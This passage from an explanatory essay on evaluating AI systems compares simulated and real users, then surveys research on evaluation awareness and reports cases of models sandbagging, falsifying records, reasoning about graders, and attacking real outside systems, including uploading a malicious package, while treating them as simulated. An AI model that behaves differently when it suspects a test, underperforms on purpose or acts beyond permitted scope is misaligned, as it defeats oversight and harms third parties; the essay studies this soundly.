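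OpenAI says the method can't measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including a single case. Across hundreds of millions of real conversations, the failure would happen dozens of times.

How much this matters depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the move toward measuring real traffic, because he cares little whether someone can trick a model into a hateful statement as long as such statements are rare in practice. That is sensible for hateful statements but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, where testers want to know whether the failure can happen at all. Deliberately chosen prompts are a much faster way to find out, and Williams and colleagues recommend keeping such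 tests. They also suggest that future simulations could include extra conversations of the kinds most likely to go wrong and then correct the rates for the oversampling. Even this can't reveal a failure that depends on something no past user could have asked for, such as a tool that the old model didn't have.

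## Do simulated users reveal the failures that real users meet?

Because deployment simulation stops after one reply, testers who want whole conversations often use simulated users instead.

To test the bank's assistant, developers might give a second language model a persona (an anxious tenant who writes short messages), a goal (recovering rent sent to the wrong account) and facts to disclose, such as the date of the payment. The second model writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and they continue until the simulated customer is satisfied or gives up, or the conversation reaches a length limit. A program or another model then scores the result, for instance by checking where the money ended up in a mock database.

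These instructions resemble the situation sheets that the Göttingen actors received, but the actors also had a text to speak. A simulated user has to generate every message and determine what to reveal, when to object and when to accept an answer. Actors can draw on their own experience as customers, such as losing an order number, whereas a language model has mostly learned to be a helpful assistant. The 42 actors each had their own habits, but a test often uses one model to play every customer, and that model may even be the same one as the assistant.

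### The Oxford medical trial

The best-known comparison of real and simulated users is a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. It came out in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public make medical decisions (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

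The trial had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a student gets a severe headache on a night out. The scenario includes a vital clue (looking down hurts) and some distractions (he has just finished his exams). The student has a bleed around the brain and should go to hospital at once. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

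The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had simulated patients consult the models in place of people.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% |
| People consulting the models | at most 34.5% |

The simulated patients revealed part of the problem. Accuracy was 60 points lower for people consulting the models than for the models alone, and the simulation predicted 34 of those points. But it would still have led to the wrong decision, because the simulated patients' 60.7% accuracy made the chatbots seem better than people's usual methods, when people did worse with them.

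Both the participants and the models made mistakes in these conversations. One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't mention their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another.

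Participants often didn't use the chatbot's correct suggestions. GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as participants gave one in their final answers. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the right diagnosis often came up during the chat, but that the person no longer considered it a real possibility by the end. A test that scored only the chatbot's messages would count those conversations as successes.

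The simulated patients' instructions help explain why they did better. The researchers told the model to put the scenario into everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. But the model still had the whole scenario and no reason to think the location of a pain was unimportant. It also probably couldn't ignore what it knew about gallstones when choosing among the chatbot's suggestions.

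The human participants were also acting from a script, and The Decoder points out that sick people may communicate differently. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts, but may be in too much pain to type a careful description. The trial also used models that are now old, without the standing instructions that a consumer chatbot has. It is good evidence that simulated patients can mislead, but the 26-point gap may not apply to current chatbots.

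### The same customer-service tasks

τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and it normally uses a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave its 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant each time. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

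The real gap could be larger, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that an automatic judge rated as good role-play. This filter removed people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some who misunderstood the task, and a business has to serve confused customers too.

τ-bench counts a task as a success only if the database ends up exactly as expected, so neither figure is the share of satisfied customers. People said they had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Comparing people with simulators is still fair because the same check applied to both.

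An average can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the assistant for both the human and the simulated customers, and it also played the simulated ones. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. American participants averaged a similar 45.2%, but they succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had always failed.

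Some of the difference on the hardest tasks probably arises because each task had only five simulated runs. A task that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the tasks that scored 0% were probably possible. The same kind of luck can't explain the overestimate at 60%. Simulated customers averaged 67.8% across all the shop tasks, so tasks that scored 60% should on average have scored slightly higher on a rerun. Still, with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could change the result a lot.

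The simulator also represented some people better than others. Among the Americans, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the simulated success rates were off by 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 points for the Black speakers.

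Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones, and the user alone in 18 of the simulated conversations and 28 of the human ones. A developer who read only the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the assistant's mistakes and too little on helping customers who misunderstand.

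### Do simulated users rank systems correctly?

The two customer-service studies each used only one assistant with their human participants, so neither shows whether simulated users would pick the right assistant. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on math problems or documents with one of nine assistants and then rated it. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the new conversations.

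With a plain prompt, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile covers more than 25 traits, such as message length, grammar and how well the student understands each concept.

These correlations probably overstate how well the method ranks assistants. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document. If people and simulators both give lower ratings on hard problems, the correlation rises even if the simulators can't tell the assistants apart. The profiles also came from the human conversations that the simulators were imitating, so they may work less well for other users.

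The strongest evidence on ranking agents comes from people working on their own projects. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an AI agent. Six simulators replayed the users' side of these sessions with nine agents. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the agents with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

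The simulator that ranked the agents best used the SimulatorArena method, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real one. With nine agents and no ties, this means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order, compared with 18 expected from guessing. The simulator that scored highest for overall resemblance to users, which was based on Sonnet 5, got only about 26 pairs right (a correlation of 0.44). Testers therefore can't assume that the most lifelike simulator is also the best at comparing systems.

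Some simulated users also accepted work that didn't meet the request. A real user had asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. In one replay, an agent delivered both images. In another, the agent delivered only text prompts for generating them elsewhere and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If it is this easily satisfied in a safety test, it will also miss an assistant that falsely claims to have finished a task.

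### Why simulated users are easier to serve

Simulated users tend to give complete information. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", failed the account check and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, then confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method. The human needed eight turns and the simulator three. So the bank's simulated customers may never test what the assistant does when someone can't answer the security questions.

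Simulated users are also more cooperative and articulate than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. When the assistant opened the wrong reservation, a human participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else to do.

Some simulators do part of the assistant's work. In one session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed, the real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. When the model Terra played the user, its messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did.

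Simulated users are sometimes less calm than people, though. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as human participants did, and in one conversation about exchanging luggage, its simulated user wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck". This resembles the stereotyped emotion that actors express when they perform a single line.

It is less clear how much an assistant's success rate rises when the simulated user shares its habits. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o as the assistant, success rates ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four user simulators. The rate was 67.8%, near the bottom, when GPT-4o also played the user, so these results don't suggest that a model succeeds more often with a copy of itself.

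Training against a simulator may be a bigger problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants that trained by talking to one simulator and then worked with people. Testing them with other simulators reproduced the gap seen with people. An assistant can apparently adapt to the behavior of the simulator it trained with, so tests should include others.

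### Can better simulators close the gap?

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person made it worse at predicting success rates in a test by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. They asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks, and its prediction error grew from 18 to 29 points. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but it became twice as uncertain as people and showed less emotion than before.

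Other researchers train simulators on what real users wrote. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that UserLM, a model trained on real people's side of chatbot conversations, substantially lowers assistants' apparent performance. Scores could drop because the simulator exposes real weaknesses or because it imitates users badly. On τ-bench, the assistant succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialized simulators than with humans. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

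Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models to simulate customers, using 87,677 real support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers who compared conversations rated the best model's almost as realistic as the real ones and far more realistic than GPT-4o-mini's. But a classifier could tell that model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time. The researchers didn't test whether a support assistant fails as often with these simulated customers as with real ones.

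*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) did compare failures. Its system, CUE, reads a real user's conversation and writes instructions that make another model imitate the user's behavior and style. They tested it on 483 of the human τ-bench conversations, in which the assistant had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the assistant's success rate with each method's simulated users was from its rate with the human users. RealUserSim is an earlier method that also builds personas from real conversations.

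| Model playing the user | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 | 12 |

CUE removed nearly half of the error with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and made the error much worse with Llama. With all three models, RealUserSim's personas did worse than no persona. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make the user sound more human but also change how cooperative the user is or how hard the task is.

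Progress on simulated ratings looks steadier. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reused *SimulatorArena*'s human ratings as a test. At every model size, ratings from trained simulators tracked the human ratings better than ratings from prompted simulators did.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is cheap and repeatable. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their human conversations and estimated that simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. They then used simulated users to test 18 assistants, twice as many as their participants had used. A tester can also give two assistants the same simulated customer with the same problem, whereas a real customer who has solved the problem with one assistant can't approach the other in the same way.

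The best reason to simulate users is that some tests could hurt real people. Nobody should recruit suicidal volunteers to find out whether a chatbot gives them dangerous advice. *PatientHub* (2026) cites this risk as a reason to use simulated patients, and notes that they cost less than standardized patients (people trained to act out an illness). *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) makes a similar ethical argument for its simulated help-seeker, which draws on transcripts of real counseling.

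Simulated users are hardest to check in mental-health support, where they are most needed. No published study seems to have run the same mental-health safety test with both real and simulated users. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots that uses simulated users, warns that it isn't clear what realistic conversations should look like. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. The same objection applies to simulators built from counseling transcripts.

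The partial checks that exist suggest problems similar to those in customer service. In *PatientAct* (2026), existing simulated therapy clients were reasonably good at staying in character and showing suitable emotions, but fell short in how they shared information and pushed back. In *The Average Patient* (2026), simulated patients answered individual questions on psychiatric questionnaires differently from real people with the same total score. A simulated patient can therefore have a realistic overall level of depression but an unrealistic mix of symptoms, which matters if the chatbot's safety depends on noticing a particular symptom.

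## Do models behave differently when an input looks staged?

A simulated customer who is too polite and articulate can also spoil a test by revealing that it is one. This is barely a problem for a simple speech recognizer, which only transcribes recordings, so if it mishears a synthetic voice, the cause is in the sound. But the bank's assistant runs on a language model whose vast training text includes discussion of how people test AI systems. If a caller's story seems invented, the model may treat the call as a test and insist on an identity check that it would skip for a real customer. The test could then give the wrong result even if the testers chose exactly the right kind of call.

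Campbell and Stanley used the term "reactive effects" for the way people can behave differently when a situation looks staged. For language models, researchers use the term "evaluation awareness", which covers both a model's ability to recognize a test and its stated belief that it is in one.

### How well can models recognize a test?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first systematic measurement. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

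Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, including several newer ones, and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. The transcripts had changed since 2025, so the two sets of scores can't show how much models have improved.

OpenAI's own tests were much easier to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was a test. They also used automated monitors to search the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The monitors also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing the model.

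| Source of transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

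The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic fit this explanation, since many involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments, which resemble exams.

These figures correspond to a score of about 0.97, while OpenAI's models scored 0.78 to 0.83 in EvalDetectBench. The choice of transcripts probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues included many real coding sessions, which are harder to tell from coding tests than ordinary chats are.

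Smaller models seem to recognize little besides format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download. The best scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts where test questions could look like casual chat and real requests could look like test questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

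Researchers disagree about what makes some models better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) found that larger models were better at it. Nayan and colleagues found that size had only a weak effect, about 0.07 points for a model ten times as large. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 points.

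A test's format is fairly easy to disguise, but an odd request may still reveal that it is a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. If so, adding a convincing account number to an implausible call won't do much to make the bank's test seem real to the model.

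Simulated deployment avoids most of these cues because real users wrote the messages. GPT-5.2 labeled almost the same share of simulated and real conversations as tests. But this was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations with users. Li and colleagues found that every judge considered conversations with Claude models more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. A model replaying another company's conversations might therefore judge them less natural than its own.

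### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

The detection figures measure GPT-5.2's ability to identify tests when asked, not whether it checks for them unprompted or would behave differently if it did.

Suppose the bank's assistant skips the identity check on 3% of calls it identifies as real and 0.5% of calls it identifies as tests. Suppose also that it recognizes 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real calls for tests, roughly as GPT-5.2 did. It would then skip the check on about 0.5% of test calls and 2.9% of real ones, so the test would understate the real rate by a factor of more than five. If the assistant recognized tests equally well but behaved the same on them as on real calls, the test would be accurate.

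Testers therefore have to measure separately whether models can distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines both.

A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in six open models that differs between "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, at some stage of processing, this pattern also helped separate real chats from test questions. But on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness. The strength of the pattern hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test (the correlation was always below 0.19).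 A strong correlation would have been hard to find with so few mentions, but reading the outputs would clearly have missed most of whatever the pattern represents.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that a model can behave differently in test-like settings without mentioning testing. They trained models to add a certain kind of note to code more often in test-like settings, then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still added the notes 7% more often in test-like settings, and another 65.3% more often. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the result shows that such a gap is possible but not that ordinary models have one.

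A more immediate problem is that models that mention tests can make an evaluation's results unreliable. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test too often.

### Does awareness make models behave better?

One worry is that models behave well only when they think someone is checking, and some evidence supports this. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. According to Bharadwaj's summary of their work, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer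 than they are.

But awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem gave models harmful tasks and strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with test awareness. The table shows how often the models carried out tasks presented as real.

| Model | Unchanged | More aware | Less aware |
|---|---|---|---|
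| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Making Qwen3 less aware of being tested doubled its harmful compliance, which fits the worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. The other two models became more compliant when they were more aware, perhaps because they thought the task was an exercise and tried to do what the tester wanted. A test that looks staged could therefore make Qwen3 seem safer than it is and QwQ seem more dangerous. But changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, so these numbers don't measure how much a more realistic prompt would change the results.

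The difference may come from what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Both kinds of reasoning count as evaluation awareness, so a single awareness score would hide this gap in compliance.

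Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, varying only the introduction. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made no difference on average (18.1%), but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

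Nayan and colleagues found that telling models the situation was real made them safer on average. This result doesn't support their conclusion that test results overstate how safely models behave in use, at least as a general rule. Mentioning a grader had nearly the same effect, so the models may have become more cautious because the prompt sounded serious. The prompts also differed from natural use, where callers don't usually say that they are real.

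Training can also change how often models think about tests. OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined o3 during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Its reasoning mentioned alignment tests in 2% of such tests at first and 20.6% later, although OpenAI wasn't training it on them. Its behavior didn't improve to match, and in many of the tests it misbehaved about as often as before or more often.

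Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether it would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions on its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI doesn't know whether results on the first test improved because the model's motives did or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

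### When models take real systems for a test

GPT-5.2 labeled about one in twenty real conversations as a test. This mistake would do no harm if a model is more careful in tests, but it could do a lot of harm if the model acts as if nothing in a test matters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

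In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its reasoning steps. So it could recognize real systems, but it discounted the signs once it had started on the task.

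Anthropic then replayed a key moment with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. It gave up its original route only when it was told outright in a message that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

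Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it continued the attack (69% of replays before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A clearer rule about permission would therefore have changed this model's test result much more than a more realistic target.

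Anthropic said in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation because it was based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now thinks their reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue. It also suggests that models may tend to assume a simulation when in doubt, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

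The company tried to reproduce the behavior in simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The models might have stopped if the systems had been real, in which case these rates overstate how often they would cause harm outside a test. But the original incidents show that a model can reason this way when the situation is real, so believing it is in a test doesn't make its behavior harmless.

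Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested the kind of situation in which the models failed, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Because of this gap in test selection, more realistic tests alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the incidents.

### Can a voice give the test away?

All of these results come from text. No published study seems to have measured whether an audio-language model treats an acted or synthesized voice as a sign of a test, or answers differently because of it. It also seems unknown whether such models can tell acted emotion from spontaneous emotion, which people find hard. Detecting synthetic speech is its own research field, but a model that can recognize a synthetic voice won't necessarily conclude that someone is testing it, since some real callers can't speak and use speech programs instead.

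The possibility that models respond differently to staged inputs matters for tests such as the one by Feng and colleagues, in which every request was synthetic. If a synthetic voice led a model to treat a request as a test, it would probably have done so in the neutral and angry versions alike. This could have shifted all of the model's unsafe rates without creating a gap between emotions. A gap could arise if the most intense anger sounded more theatrical than the rest and the model treated it as role-play. This might explain MiniCPM-o's jump in harmful answers to very angry voices, but distorted sound or a real weakness to anger would explain it equally well. The wording of AdvBench's tidy, openly harmful requests may also reveal the test, whatever the voice sounds like.

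To check whether a model behaves differently when a request sounds staged, testers could play it the same ordinary requests in real callers' voices and in synthetic copies. In one set of trials they would ask the model whether each request was a test, and in another they would only record its answers. If the synthetic copies changed the answers, the testers would need to rule out mishearing by checking that the model transcribed both versions correctly. They could then tell the model that some of the synthetic voices belonged to real customers who use speech programs. If the difference shrank, a likely cause would be that the model had taken the synthetic voices as a sign of a test.

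## What have builders of emotional speech collections learned?

Testers need recordings of real callers, including upset ones, to compare with synthetic copies. Such recordings are hard to get, and researchers who build collections of emotional speech have tried several substitutes.

### Five ways to get emotional speech

Having actors read set sentences gives researchers the most control. *A New Emotion Database* (Douglas-Cowie, Cowie and Schröder, 2000) describes a Danish collection in which four actors read the words for "yes" and "no", nine sentences and two passages, each in five emotional states. The words never change, so any difference between the angry and sad versions is in the voice. The ethical problems are small because the actors know what they are recording and can agree to its use. But nothing has happened to upset the actors, and no one is there to answer them. Researchers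 also often choose neutral wording, which removes the words real speakers use to show what they feel.

Improvised scenes put emotional speech back into a conversation. In *MSP-IMPROV*, Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017) had pairs of actors improvise scenes designed to lead one of them to say a particular sentence. This gave the researchers the same words in several emotions without a script. The speakers are still acting in these scenes, but *Semi-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition with Ladder Networks* (2019) notes that the collection also includes the actors' talk during breaks, which is more natural.

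In mood induction, researchers try to evoke real emotion by showing people films, asking them about their lives or giving them a frustrating task. For the MuSE collection, described in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development (2023)*, 28 students watched short videos and answered emotional questions, once during final exams and once afterward. Researchers choose the trigger, but they don't control what people say and can't be sure that the trigger worked. For ethical reasons, they can also induce only fairly mild emotions. MuSE partly avoided this problem by using stress that the students would have been under anyway.

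In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants talk to a machine that they believe works on its own, but a hidden operator controls it. The E-Wiz and FAU Aibo recordings were both made this way. FAU Aibo contains about nine hours of German speech from 51 children, who thought that a robot dog was obeying their commands. The operator had the dog follow a fixed plan in which it sometimes disobeyed. Some children scolded it and others talked to it as if it were a baby, which a researcher writing instructions for actors might not have thought of. Because the method deceives participants about the study's purpose, they can't fully consent beforehand, so researchers should explain it afterwards and let them withdraw their recordings. With children, researchers also need the parents' permission.

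Batliner, Fischer and colleagues used hidden operators in *Desperately Seeking Emotions* because they wanted call-center systems to detect when a caller was getting angry and transfer the call to a person. *How to find trouble in communication* (2003) compared acted and read speech with the speech of people who believed they were making appointments with a faulty computer. The closer the situation came to real use, the less the tone of voice revealed. People who are annoyed with a machine can also repeat themselves or rephrase the request, so the researchers proposed looking for signs of trouble in the conversation as well as for anger in the voice. A test in which an actor says a single angry line can't include repetition or rephrasing.

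Recording real events gives researchers the least control. Douglas-Cowie's group in Belfast first tried to get natural emotion in a studio. They asked postgraduates who knew each other well to discuss topics they felt strongly about, with a third student told to provoke the other two. Some students smiled throughout but later reported very negative feelings. The team then had a researcher talk to friends and colleagues for one or two hours each, because people tend to relax after the first hour. Even when the friends talked about bereavement, they rarely showed strong emotion.

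The team found stronger emotion on television, mostly in talk shows where members of the public discussed divorce, death or drugs. They added interviews from a religious program to get more positive emotion, and left out anything that seemed staged. But talk-show guests may play up to their audience. Secretly recording people in private would avoid that, but it would usually be unethical.

### How MSP-Podcast works

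MSP-Podcast, the collection of podcast clips used to test several of the recognizers discussed earlier, consists of speech that people had already published. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, describe how they built it over ten years:

1. Find podcasts on subjects likely to stir emotion, such as crime, politics or personal struggles. Keep those with clear English speech and a license that allows copying. The team found 79% of its 6,007 podcasts by hand and the rest with a script.
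2. Cut the podcasts into speaking turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, with at least five words each. Shorter turns give raters too little to judge, and the emotion may change during longer ones.
3. Use software to drop turns with a lot of music or noise, or with more than one speaker.
4. Run emotion recognizers on the millions of turns that remain, rank the turns by each recognizer's scores, and pick from the top of the lists. The final system used more than 48 criteria.
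5. Have a trained person listen to the selected turns and remove unsuitable ones, including those with swearing.
6. Have at least five people rate each turn. They choose one main emotion from eight (or "other"), mark every emotion they hear from a longer list, and score how positive, active and dominant the speaker sounds from 1 to 7.

The final version has 409 hours of speech in 267,905 turns, from more than 3,600 identified speakers.

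Much of the cleaning removes what makes an angry phone call hard to handle. A recording of two people shouting over each other would fail the third step, and one of a caller swearing would fail the fifth. About 59% of the eye patients' turns were one or two words long, and none of those would have passed the second step. The podcast speakers are also addressing an audience, not trying to get something from a machine. MSP-Podcast is natural speech, but a recognizer that does well on it could still do badly on a bank's phone line.

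### Strong emotion is rare

The Belfast team spent four months recording television programs chosen for their emotional content. They identified 45 usable broadcasts, with about two strongly emotional episodes in each. Their collection had 239 clips of 100 people. Many of the clips were neutral ones included for comparison, and observers hesitated to call some of the others truly emotional.

Mild emotion is much easier to find. In *Building A Naturalistic Emotional Speech Corpus by Retrieving Expressive Behaviors*, Mariooryad, Lotfian and Busso (2014) drew 50 random sentences from phone calls in which strangers discussed an assigned topic. Most raters agreed on an emotion for about 30% of the sentences, more than the researchers had expected. With only 50 sentences, the true share could easily be 20% or 40%.

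For one test set, the builders of MSP-Podcast skipped the automatic search and labeled every suitable turn from 117 podcasts. Comparing that set with the rest of the collection can show the search's effect. The shares below are calculated from their published counts and exclude a third test set, which they built with equal numbers of each emotion.

| Label | Without the search | With the search |
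|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.8% | 28.8% |
| Happiness | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Anger | 3.6% | 14.1% |
| Sadness | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Surprise | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Fear | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| No agreement | 19.4% | 18.1% |

At these rates, a tester who wants 400 angry clips would have to label about 11,000 turns without the search and 2,800 with it. With five raters per turn, the search saves about 41,000 ratings. Even the unsearched set probably contains more emotion than ordinary talk, because the team chose podcasts on emotional subjects.

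Anyone building a test set that includes very upset callers must search for them, because a random sample of practical size will contain few or none.

### The search decides what turns up

The search made anger about four times as common but didn't make fear any more common. Chance could explain part of this, because the unsearched set has only 116 fearful turns and a few podcasts may have supplied many of them. But a search that worked as well for fear as for anger would have produced a visible increase.

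An earlier search was even more clearly biased, toward happy speech. Mariooryad and colleagues trained programs to tell emotional speech from neutral speech, then ran them on the phone calls. Raters heard emotion in most of the 100 sentences the combined programs ranked highest, but about half of the sentences were happy, and many contained laughter. The researchers attributed this to the calls being friendly. The method probably contributed too, because a program trained to detect any emotion will rank an obvious laugh above a restrained complaint.

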